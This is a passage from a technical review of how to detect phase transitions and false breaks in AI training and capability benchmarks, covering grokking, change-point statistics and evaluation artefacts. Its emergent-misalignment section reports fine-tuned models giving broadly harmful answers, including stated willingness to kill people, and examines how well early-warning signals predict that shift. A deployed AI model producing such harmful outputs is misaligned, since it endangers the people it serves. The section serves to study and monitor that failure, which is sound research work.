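Both distances peak between the third and fourth checkpoints, where the answers change. A total variation of 0.68 means that someone who saw a single answer could guess which side it came from with 84% accuracy, compared with 50% if the two sides were identical.

Longer outputs have too many possible texts to add up, so the program samples texts from each checkpoint and calculates how probable each one is under both groups by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Arnold and colleagues generated 1,536 texts of ten tokens for every prompt and checkpoint.

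When L is small, a single odd checkpoint can look like a transition. Suppose the probability of yes is 0.1 at every checkpoint except one, where it is 0.7. With L = 1, the linear dissimilarity is 0.38 on both sides of that checkpoint, the same as for a lasting shift from 0.1 to 0.7. With L = 6, a lasting shift still scores 0.38, but the odd checkpoint scores 0.02.

In a Pythia model, Arnold and colleagues saw clear peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 when they used L = 1 and very short prompts such as "I" or "?". The checkpoints on either side of each peak gave nearly the same outputs, so the peaks were outliers and not transitions. With L = 6, the outputs changed most at the start of training, and there was another peak around step 80,000. The weights of one layer also changed quickly at about that time, but nobody intervened on the layer to test whether it caused the change in outputs.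 This peak needs further checking because one of the L = 1 outliers was near the same step.

A peak can also come from a smooth but fast change. Closer checkpoints help distinguish this from an abrupt jump, because when the change is smooth, the linear dissimilarity between neighbouring checkpoints shrinks with the square of their spacing. If the probability of yes climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 over 1,000 steps, the dissimilarity between the two ends is 0.36. A checkpoint in the middle, where the probability is 0.5, has a dissimilarity of about 0.10 from each end. If the probability instead jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at a single step, the middle checkpoint still has a dissimilarity of 0.36 from one of the ends.

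The method can find changes that nobody thought to test for. It still needs a threshold based on its false-alarm rate, because any noisy series has local peaks. It also treats all changes in the text alike, so a model that starts ending its answers with an exclamation mark can produce as high a peak as one that starts giving dangerous advice.

### Order parameters for emergent misalignment

The kind of change matters a great deal in emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model broadly harmful. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including some that expressed a willingness to kill people.

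Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch, who had also worked on the distance method, studied emergent misalignment in 2025 using order parameters for different aspects of the model's behaviour. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that the behaviour changed well after the peak in the gradient norm, which Arnold and Lörch regarded as an early warning. The gradient norm measures how steeply the loss changes with the model's parameters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Arnold and Lörch also found that alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour. Alignment worsened last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. A detector that measured only the overall distance between outputs would therefore have responded mainly to the change in style and dated the harmful change too early.

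A warning signal is useful only if the harmful behaviour reliably follows it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Near step 200 of the first phase, they saw a spike in the gradient norm and a sharp turn in the direction in which the trained parameters were moving. Neither coincided with the rise in misaligned answers, and the turn did not recur when they went back to risky advice. Their comparison is indirect, because the turn came from a run with a very small set of trainable parameters and the misalignment scores came from a run with a larger set. Arnold and Lörch also found a delay, so the timing alone does not contradict them. The absence of the turn in the later phase is a bigger problem for using it as a warning.

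Rao and colleagues also found a false effect in the other direction. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, which stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

Schreiber and Goldstein studied the timing of misalignment in more models, fine-tuning twelve open models on insecure code with two seeds each and training matching controls on secure code. Only two of the twelve became significantly more misaligned than their controls with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In the seven runs that showed the effect, at the last checkpoint without significant misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. The timing varied between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, this last checkpoint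 came at step 12 of 40 with one seed and step 24 with the other.

This definition of onset can make a gradual change look late and sudden. The researchers called a checkpoint safe if its answers did not differ significantly from the control's, so a checkpoint with a small early rise in misalignment would still count as safe. In one DeepSeek run, though, the alignment gap stayed near zero up to step 8 and then widened sharply.

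Stopping training early avoided the significant misalignment in five of the seven runs while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. For GPT-4o, whose checkpoints the researchers couldn't access, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed about three quarters of the misalignment. These results support the claim that continued training causes the misalignment, but they don't identify a mechanism, because early stopping would prevent any behaviour that appears late in training.

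Other evidence suggests a gradual change. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Phi-4 models on several narrow datasets. In most cases, misalignment rose logarithmically as the training loss fell, so each halving of the loss added about the same amount. Misalignment could still rise suddenly when measured against training steps, because the loss itself sometimes dropped very quickly. None of these studies shows that the change gets sharper as a system grows, so they do not establish a phase transition in the physicist's sense. Schreiber and Goldstein did find stronger misalignment in larger models, but that result is about the size of the effect, not how sharply it appears.

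### Hidden states of a training run

Hu and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each run into stages. At every checkpoint, they calculated 14 simple metrics of the network's weights, such as their average size and spread. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to these metrics. The model assumes that a run is always in one of a few unseen states, that each state has its own typical values for the metrics, and that the next state depends only on the current one. The researchers chose the number of states using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), calculated on held-out runs.

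Suppose a single metric averages 0 in state A and 3 in state B, with a noise standard deviation of 1, and the chance of leaving the current state is 5% at each checkpoint. A run is known to be in state A, and its next three readings are all 2.0, which is closer to B's average. The probability that the run is now in B rises to 19% after the first reading, 56% after the second and 85% after the third. Changes of state are rare, so one such reading is not enough to make B the more likely state. Unlike the detectors for a single break, the model can also detect when a run returns to an earlier state.

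In the modular addition task, runs with different seeds took different paths through the states. The fastest runs went straight from the initial state to the low-loss state, and their weight norm (the overall size of the weights) fell by 1.68 standard deviations as they left the initial state. In slower runs, the weight norm fell by either less (0.59) or more (2.08), and the runs then went through one or two extra states. Hu and colleagues use the term "detour" for an optional state associated with slower learning.

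They then changed the training set-up to see whether the detours would disappear. The R² in the last column shows how well the share of time spent in each state accounts for the time a run took to learn the task:

| Task | Training set-up | Do the paths fork? | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Original | Yes | 0.98 |
| Modular addition | Stabilised | No | 0.51 |
| Image recognition (CIFAR-100) | Original | No | 0.09 |
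| Image recognition (CIFAR-100) | Destabilised | Yes | 0.91 |

Training on modular addition became more stable with smaller batches of data and layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale. The network learned about 30 times faster, and runs from all seeds followed the same path. Removing similar stabilising features from the image network had the opposite effect. The long delay in grokking therefore comes from the training set-up, not the task.

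This intervention changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the weight norm as the cause. Ziming Liu and colleagues, cited by Hu and colleagues, provide better evidence. They corrected grokking by holding the weight norm fixed during training, and could induce it on other data by choosing an unfavourable norm.

The R² values of 0.9 and above are less impressive than they look, because the time shares partly reflect the convergence time that the regression predicts. If two runs have the same number of checkpoints and one takes twice as long to reach the final state, it spends twice as large a share of the run in the earlier states. Hu and colleagues use the regression only to interpret the states, not to forecast.

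A change of state is also weak evidence of a break, because the model has to divide every run into discrete states, even a smooth one. Hu and colleagues describe learning on CIFAR-100 as smooth, yet the model divided it into a chain of states. An analyst who wants to claim a transition should first fit the same model to simulated smooth runs and see how many states it finds.

### Measures that move before behaviour

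An internal progress measure tracks a quantity inside the network that changes as a new ability develops. Examples include spectral entropy and the strength of the wave components in modular addition. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* reports that calculating spectral entropy adds less than 1% overhead to training in standard set-ups. It also reports that the weights grow before the entropy collapses, and that growth alone does not produce grokking. The paper does not claim to have fully established causation.

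The local learning coefficient is a more general measure. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings near a local minimum where the loss is less than ε above its value at the minimum. As ε gets smaller, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. With one parameter w and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, λ is 1/4. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 narrows the range of w tenfold for w² but only about threefold for w⁴.

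Both examples have a minimum loss of zero, so a network could move from one kind of region to the other and its coefficient would change while its loss and answers stayed the same. For a real network, researchers have to estimate the coefficient by sampling parameters around a checkpoint, so the estimate is noisy.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, use two internal measures. One measures how easily a token can be matched to its document, and the other counts the directions in which a document's tokens vary. On a chart of the two measures, eight trained models from five families end up in the same small region, while most of 156 networks with random weights drift away from it. Early in the training of Pythia-1.4B, the paths that different documents take through the layers do not converge near the centre of this region, but later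 they do. The researchers interpret this switch as a phase transition, with the training step as the control parameter. But a pull towards the centre that strengthened smoothly would produce the same switch, so the switch alone does not show that the change was abrupt. The researchers also expect the boundary between the trained and untrained regions to become sharper in deeper networks, and testing this would bring their claim closer to the definition of a phase transition in physics.

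Bi and colleagues have taken such a test further for grokking. Their order parameter compares how much a network's internal representations vary along their five most variable directions with how much they vary along all the rest. It is the logarithm of the ratio, so it is 0 if the top five directions hold half of the variation and 2.2 if they hold 90%. In a crossover, the variation between seeds should level off. It grew instead, and a formula for unlimited growth had an AIC 16.8 lower than one for levelling off. That is strong support for unlimited growth, although they tested only one simple formula for levelling off. The result concerns where runs end up when they get different amounts of training data. It doesn't show that the jump during a single run is a phase transition, because the training step was not the control parameter.

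Researchers disagree about whether an internal measure has to change before the visible jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the jump as a delayed sign of slow internal change. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that a network gets stuck in a poor but stable state until random noise in training happens to push it out. In that case, the network could look much the same until shortly before the jump. The theory predicts that the logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. Doubling the batch size would turn a wait of 100 time units into one of 10,000. This prediction is easy to test, but so far the evidence comes mainly from a simplified, exactly solvable model. Hu and colleagues saw faster learning with smaller batches, which fits the prediction, but they had also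 added layer normalisation.

Even when an internal measure changes before accuracy does, the gap may come from how accuracy is scored. Exact-match accuracy on long answers rises late, so nearly any continuous measure will start to rise earlier. A fair test would compare the internal measure with the log-probability of the correct answer. To show that the measure tracks a cause of the jump in accuracy, a researcher would also have to change the measured quantity directly and check whether the jump happens at a different time.

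### Word statistics in a small transformer

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* looks for a transition in text generated by a small network. Noah Hong and Tao Hong trained the character-level network on a small collection of Shakespeare, using five seeds and 600 epochs. At each checkpoint, they generated 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Several statistics changed together around epochs 230 to 250. The average length of the correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply.

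Hong and Hong also divided the text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct ones in each. Counts of events that occur independently at a constant rate follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The ratio of variance to mean for correct words started near 1 and fell, while the ratio for incorrect words started low and rose towards 1. The researchers treat this swap as a sign that the network had reorganised.

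The swap has a simpler explanation. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a window has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p). The ratio is therefore 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones:

| Share of correct words | Ratio for correct words | Ratio for incorrect words |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |

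A steady rise in the share of correct words would produce the same swap, even if the words were otherwise in random order. These two ratios mostly measure the same thing, which weakens the paper's argument that several independent measures agree. The paper also tracks the distance from a Poisson distribution, but that depends on the share of correct words too.

The temporary rise in errors is similarly ambiguous. Hong and Hong compare it to a physical system that has to cross a barrier between two states. But errors could also rise because the network starts to write longer words, which can be wrong in many more ways, since there are 26 possible strings of one letter and 17,576 of three.

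The study therefore shows a fairly fast change that recurs in all five seeds of one small network. The researchers leave varying the size of the system to future work. They also did not intervene, so their explanation, that the network tries out fragments and then settles on whole words, is still a hypothesis.

### Attention heads and human reading

People take longer to read words they don't expect, and a language model's probabilities help predict how long. Early in training, the predictions of reading time get better as the model improves. After a certain point, they stop improving or get worse, although the model keeps getting better at predicting text. Earlier work placed this turning point at about two billion tokens of training. Aoyama and Wilcox suspected that it depends instead on when specialised attention heads form, and they looked at induction heads and at heads that link words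 according to grammar.

They measured how well language models fit four collections of human reading times, using Pythia models and small GPT-2 models that they trained themselves. Varying the batch size changed when the heads formed. In three of the four collections, the fit was best at about the time the heads formed, across a thousandfold range in the amount of training. This is good evidence against a fixed turning point at two billion tokens.

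The timing alone does not show that the heads caused the decline, so Aoyama and Wilcox switched off one head at a time in trained models. If specialised heads caused the decline, removing them should have improved the fit more than removing others. Of 200 correlations between how specialised a head was and the effect of removing it, more than half were not significant. Aoyama and Wilcox report that none survived a correction for the number of tests. That is hard to reconcile with their own example, a correlation of 0.7 across 48 heads, which would easily survive such a correction under the usual significance test. But removing induction heads tended to improve the fit in the Pythia models and worsen it in the GPT-2 models, so the experiment still gives little support to the idea that the heads directly cause the decline.

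In a further experiment, they kept the heads from forming. They trained two-layer GPT-2 models with an extra term in the loss,

total loss = usual loss + λ × attention paid in the unwanted pattern,

with λ set to 0.001 or 0.01. Penalising the grammatical pattern generally gave a better fit to human reading at the end of training. On one collection, the fit levelled off or kept improving where the ordinary model's fit had declined. The penalty on copying gave mixed results and made the fit worse on some collections. In many cases, some decline remained.

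The intervention therefore partly supports a role for the grammatical heads, though the penalty may also have changed what else the network learns. The evidence for induction heads is weaker, because the fit of the one-layer models also began to decline, and a one-layer network cannot form induction heads, which need two layers working together. Only the model with no attention layers showed no decline at that point.

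The experiments show only that the heads form early and quickly, although the paper's title includes "phase transition". Aoyama and Wilcox date the transition to the first checkpoint where a score passes a set threshold, but a slow, steady rise would also pass it. The checkpoints are also far apart at this stage, with Pythia models available at about one billion and two billion tokens but not in between.

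### Phases shared across architectures

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, used far more checkpoints. They analysed 1,418 model instances with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, counting each checkpoint of each seed separately. They also trained 18 models, six seeds for each of three architectures: a transformer, a modern recurrent network (RWKV) and a state-space model (Mamba). They trained all three on the same text in the same order.

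For each checkpoint, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each of about 78,000 words in real sentences. They then tried to predict these values from three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words in a large body of text, and how similar its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. The weights of these three in a regression changed over training in the same order in every model:

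- In the first phase, the models come to rely on how common a word is, and the weight on similarity of meaning rises too.
- In the second, the weight on word frequency falls and the weight on the previous four words rises.
- In the third, the weights change more slowly and begin to settle.

At the end of the first phase, the three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. The figure then fell but stayed above 50% even for the largest models. Different seeds gave almost identical curves. From step 80 onwards, the correlation between any two architectures' predictions was at least 0.93.

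These phases recur more reliably than the transitions in the other two studies, but they are not phase transitions in the physics sense. The first phase gives way to the second when a weight stops rising and starts to fall, which can happen on a smooth curve. The boundary between the second and third is even less definite, because the changes only slow down. The models also don't share a common threshold. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models entered them later than the smaller one.

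Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word drives the sequence, since the same sequence appears across architectures, datasets and model sizes. Their comparison shows that the sequence doesn't depend on the transformer design. But every model was trained on the same task, so the study could not test the effect of changing it. A direct test would be to train similar networks on a different task, such as filling in missing words from the text on both sides, and check whether the phases still come in the same order.

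## How noise and changed conditions produce false transitions

A break test compares a series with what noise alone would produce, so an analyst who underestimates the noise will find breaks that aren't there. Searching over possible break dates without correcting for the search has the same effect, and all-or-nothing scoring can make smooth progress look like a jump. Errors that carry over from one reading to the next, a lucky training run, or a change to the test partway through can also create false breaks.

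### Neighbouring readings that share their errors

Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same network, so if one happens to do unusually well on a set of questions, the next probably will too. If each error carries over a share φ of the previous one (the autocorrelation, as in the model of critical slowing down), n readings estimate the mean about as precisely as n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent ones. With φ = 0.8, 90 checkpoints are about as informative as 90 × 0.2/1.8 = 10 independent ones.

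An ordinary test counts them as 90 and makes the standard error three times too small. Suppose the true level never changes, and an analyst compares the average of the first 45 checkpoints with the average of the last 45, using the usual 5% critical value:

| Autocorrelation | 90 checkpoints are worth | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 48 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 51% |
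| 0.9 | 5 | 65% |

Saving checkpoints more often doesn't help. Doubling their number from 90 to 180 raises the autocorrelation between neighbours from 0.8 to √0.8, or about 0.89, so the 180 checkpoints still provide only as much information as 10 independent ones.

At φ = 1 the errors never fade, and the series is a random walk, in which each reading is the last one plus a random step. In the comparison above, a random walk of 90 readings would give a false alarm more than 80% of the time. Econometricians call such a series "integrated". *Spurious Break* (Nunes, Kuan and Newbold, 1995) showed that an analyst who looks for a break in an integrated series that has none tends to find one near the middle, and *A Note on Spurious Break* (Bai, 1998) proved this mathematically. *Spurious number of breaks* (Nunes, Newbold and Kuan, 1996) showed that using BIC to choose the number of breaks gives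 far too many. A frontier series could plausibly behave a little like this, because a discovery that improves one model usually improves its successors as well.

To check for autocorrelation, the analyst can correlate each residual with the next. If 90 residuals are independent, this correlation has a standard error of about 1/√90, or 0.11, so a value above 0.2 suggests autocorrelation. A real break can also produce such a value, because a single line fitted through a jump leaves long stretches of residuals with the same sign. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) avoids this problem by using the differences between neighbouring readings, since a jump affects only one of them. In the simple model above, neighbouring differences have a correlation of −(1 − φ)/2, which is −0.5 for independent errors and −0.1 when φ is 0.8.

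The analyst can raise the threshold until the test has the intended false-alarm rate on correlated noise, as *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) does in its simulations. At φ = 0.8, the critical value rises from 1.96 to about 5.9. The analyst can also subtract φ times the previous reading from each reading and test the remainder. In simulated series of 500 readings, *Autocovariance Estimation* found that PELT and a form of binary segmentation reported too many breaks when they ignored the autocorrelation, and did much better after this kind of correction. In the bootstrap for finished series, the analyst can draw blocks of consecutive residuals instead of single ones, so that the artificial series keep the dependence. For a random walk, the analyst should test the steps between readings instead of the levels.

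Correcting for autocorrelation that isn't there can make real changes harder to detect. Subtracting 0.8 times the previous reading from each reading turns a lasting jump of 10 points into one reading of 10 followed by a lasting shift of 2. If the errors were independent, the subtraction also makes the standard deviation of the noise 28% larger. In simulations with independent noise, *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) found that the power to detect a break fell steadily as the assumed autocorrelation rose from 0 to 0.9.

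A short series gives only a rough estimate of autocorrelation. The residuals of the thirteen ECI records have an estimated autocorrelation of 0.03, with a 95% margin of ±0.54. The true value could therefore be 0.5, which would make the true standard errors about 1.7 times as large as those calculated assuming independence. It is best to report the result for several values of the autocorrelation, φ.

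### Testing many things and reporting one

If an evaluator tests 40 independent metrics for a break at the 5% level, and none has a real break, the chance of finding at least one false break is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Overlap between the metrics lowers this chance, to 5% if all 40 measure exactly the same thing.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each metric has to reach a p-value of 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false break at 5% or less, but it misses many real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false breaks among those reported. It sorts the p-values, compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/40, finds the last one that passes, and reports that one and all the smaller ones. Suppose the five smallest p-values are these:

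| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | 0.0019 | 0.00125 | 0.00250 |
| 3 | 0.0031 | 0.00125 | 0.00375 |
| 4 | 0.0048 | 0.00125 | 0.00500 |
| 5 | 0.0210 | 0.00125 | 0.00625 |

With the Bonferroni correction, one break is significant; with Benjamini–Hochberg, four are. Benjamini–Hochberg is a reasonable way to decide which metrics deserve a closer look, but Bonferroni is safer when an expensive decision rests on a single break.

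When the metrics are strongly correlated, a bootstrap loses less statistical power than a Bonferroni correction. For each artificial dataset, the analyst draws the residuals of all 40 metrics from the same checkpoints, which preserves their correlations, and records the largest F statistic across all metrics and dates. The 5% critical value is the level that this largest F exceeds in 5% of the artificial datasets.

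These corrections work only if the analyst knows how many tests there were, which is often unclear. Four scores, three starting dates and five subsets of questions allow 60 analyses, and picking the most striking chart among them counts as running all 60 tests.

The starting date alone can change the estimated trend a lot. On its original tasks, METR found a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. Ho and colleagues got a slope ratio of 1.95 from data since 2023, but about 1.7 when they added earlier models. They also refitted their scale on 100 random selections of benchmarks, and the middle 95% of the velocities ran from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year. The top of that range is about one and a half times the bottom, and only the choice of benchmarks differed.

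A false break of this kind tends to appear in one metric but not in closely related ones, or to disappear when the series starts one model later. If nobody wrote down a plan beforehand, the analyst can run every reasonable combination of analysis choices and report how many show the break. It is even better to test the same metric on readings taken after the break was first noticed.

### One lucky run at each size

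Most charts of capability against model size have one training run per size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 addition networks at each size, and the networks split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring cluster. They also trained 250 networks at each size to count, with training sequences of length up to 30 and test sequences of length 60. They found the same two clusters at many sizes.

When the researchers followed one seed number across network sizes, some curves rose steadily and others jumped. Each curve is a series of random draws, one per size, because the same seed gives unrelated starting parameters in networks of different sizes. On the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score rose more smoothly. The share of runs that got more than 20% right also mostly rose more smoothly.

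Suppose the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Someone who trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean threshold, with only failures below it and only successes above. The threshold could fall between any two adjacent sizes, and a second set of runs might well move it.

The clusters can also produce a false decline. As the networks got wider on the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered only because the chance of success dipped. Average accuracy among successful runs rose throughout.

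In language tasks, with 80 seeds per setting, the split depended on the training data and the size of the model:

- The small Qwen model had half a billion parameters, and the researchers retrained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU data, most runs scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25%, the level of guessing, or better. Above 20%, every run did about as well as guessing or better.
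- A model three times as large had no failing cluster at 10%. An evaluator with one run of each could easily have concluded that the ability appears at 1.5 billion parameters.
- They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, which a network can do by a correct grammatical rule or by a shortcut. With three layers, scores gathered around 70%. With six, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%.

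The MMLU runs all started from the same trained model, so they only approximate separate training runs. Nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times, and how much random seeds affect results at that scale is unknown.

An evaluator should suspect a false transition when scores zigzag between neighbouring model sizes, or when they are either high or low with little in between. The evaluator should then train more seeds at the sizes around the jump, and report the share of successful runs separately from their average score. If 20% of runs succeed, 14 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Telling a 40% success rate from an 80% one with the usual 80% power takes about 23 runs at each size. Testing more checkpoints of one run can't replace these extra runs, because the checkpoints all come from the same seed.

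### When the test changes

An evaluator can also create a break by changing the prompt, the tools, the reasoning budget or the grader. Epoch AI runs models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a February 2026 upgrade to the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools), the test environments and the token limits raised scores significantly. Epoch AI re-evaluated key models, and its default chart now leaves out pre-upgrade results. Without those steps, the chart would have shown a jump in February caused by the upgrade rather than by better models.

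Later that month OpenAI dropped the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as the reason and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. Scores would fall if a series switched from the automated grader to review by the software projects' maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed patches that the grader had passed and would have rejected many of them.

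Two evaluators can get different scores for the same model on the same test. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. If a time series combines developers' scores with independent ones, a change in the mix can look like a change in AI progress.

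A change in the analysis can shift the measured level even when no test is rerun. Until March 2026, METR's fitting method included a penalty that made each curve of success against task length slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the penalty lowered recent time horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 20% drop offsets a little over a month of progress, so someone comparing a February estimate with an April one could have mistaken the change in method for a slowdown.

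Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that each refit of the ECI on new data can change old scores. Suppose the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, are 2.0 units apart before Epoch AI rescales the scores, so that one unit equals 10 points. If new benchmarks widen the gap to 2.2 units, one unit equals only 9.1 points. A model one unit above GPT-5 then drops from 160 to 159.1, and a velocity of 14 points a year becomes 12.7. A series that mixes versions of the ECI can therefore show a false bend where the versions join.

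### Bridging runs

To separate a change in the test from a change in the models, an evaluator can run old models under the new conditions. METR did this in January 2026, when it replaced both its task set and its testing software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives old and new time horizons, in minutes, for seven models:

| Model | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
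| GPT-4 (later version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Joining the two versions without adjustment would misleadingly make progress look about twice as fast as it does on the new version alone. The horizon appears to double every 3.0 months from GPT-5 on the old version to Claude Opus 4.5 on the new one, compared with every 3.4 months on the old version alone and every 6.2 months on the new version alone. The error bars on single models are wide, but the distortion is still large.

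The shift also varied by model. Readings for the two early models fell and those for the later ones rose, so adding a constant to the old readings would not fix the series. The change steepened the trend since 2023, shortening the doubling time from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019, which still uses old readings for the earliest models, stayed at 196 days.

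METR isolated the effect of the software by running five models on the old tasks with both programs. The models' time horizons changed from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, 56 to 59, 94 to 78, 122 to 164, and 289 to 270. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, they fell by 6%, with a 95% interval from a 33% fall to a 31% rise. This rules out a very large average effect, but not one equal to a month or two of progress.

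Bridging models should cover the whole range of ability, since a shift that depends on ability will otherwise go unnoticed. They also have to be available, and developers had already withdrawn some of METR's older models. METR ran two others on the new tasks, with the old software, just before they were withdrawn too. An evaluator who expects to change a test should likewise run older models on the new tasks while they are still available, and should keep a dated log of every change. If a break in the results coincides with a logged change, the evaluator should do a bridging run before trying to explain the break.

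The rule for choosing which models to test is also a condition that can change. METR says it may skip some releases, and *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR adds models when it expects them to push the frontier. If an evaluator applied such a rule more strictly, models that don't push the frontier would drop out, and the series could change even though the tests had not.

### Training on the test task

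Sometimes the test stays the same but developers change how they prepare models for it. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied developers training models on material similar to the test, such as other multiple-choice questions. This falls short of cheating because the training material doesn't include the test questions themselves.

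They compared 56 base models, which have had no further training after the main phase, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They described accuracy A with this formula:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here C is training compute, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. That date was chosen because developers' reports had begun to mention such training around then.

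The newer models scored 7.3 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to 0.5 points, which is not statistically significant. The older models had scored lower because they were less prepared for these tests.

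The lead of newer models also depended on the format of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the usual method compares the probabilities that a model gives to the full text of each answer, and newer models had almost no advantage under this method. When the researchers rewrote the questions so that the model had to pick one of the listed options, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. On MMLU, the opposite change cut their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8.

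The extra training also lowered the compute at which emergence appeared. Among the older models, MMLU accuracy began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² operations before the extra training and at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times less compute, after training on 64,000 examples. A straight line on a logarithmic compute axis then explained 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. Switching to the Brier score had not removed the sharp rise. Much of the apparent threshold for knowledge was a threshold for handling multiple-choice questions, which fits the failing Qwen runs that never produced a valid answer.

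Heavy training on the task might also erase real differences between models. To test the method, the researchers first trained only some of a group of older models on the task, which put those models 8.6 points ahead of the rest on MMLU. Training all the models on the task then cut the lead to 0.6 points. This shows that the method removes an artificial advantage, but not that it would preserve a real one. Models with more compute still scored higher after the adjustment, which suggests that some real differences remain.

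An evaluator who wants to know what a model does on release should use the unadjusted score, because skill at the task is part of what the model can do. To find out whether the underlying ability jumped, the evaluator should give all the models the same preparation. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend making this a default part of benchmarking. Outsiders often can't train a closed model, but they can ask the same questions in another format and check whether the break remains.

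Ho and colleagues looked for a related effect on their capability scale. They estimated capabilities separately from recent benchmarks that leading developers report and from benchmarks those developers don't report. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps that large (the average p-value was 0.22), so this is at most weak evidence of an effect.

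### Rare breaks and frequent alarms

Even a detector with a known false-alarm rate can mislead if real breaks are rare. With 90% power and a 38% false-alarm rate, the detector of Ho and colleagues would be right in only 21% of its alarms if a tenth of the monitored periods contained a break. It would catch real breaks in 9% of all periods and raise false alarms in another 34%. The result depends heavily on how common breaks are:

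| Periods with a real break | Alarms that are real, at 38% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 27% |
| 10% | 21% | 67% |
| 30% | 50% | 89% |
| 50% | 70% | 95% |

The detector's alarm rate can reveal false alarms. If it raises an alarm in 43% of periods and nobody believes that AI progress changes course that often, most of the alarms must be false. The absence of an alarm is more useful, because when breaks occur in 10% of periods, a period without an alarm has only a 1.8% chance of containing a break.

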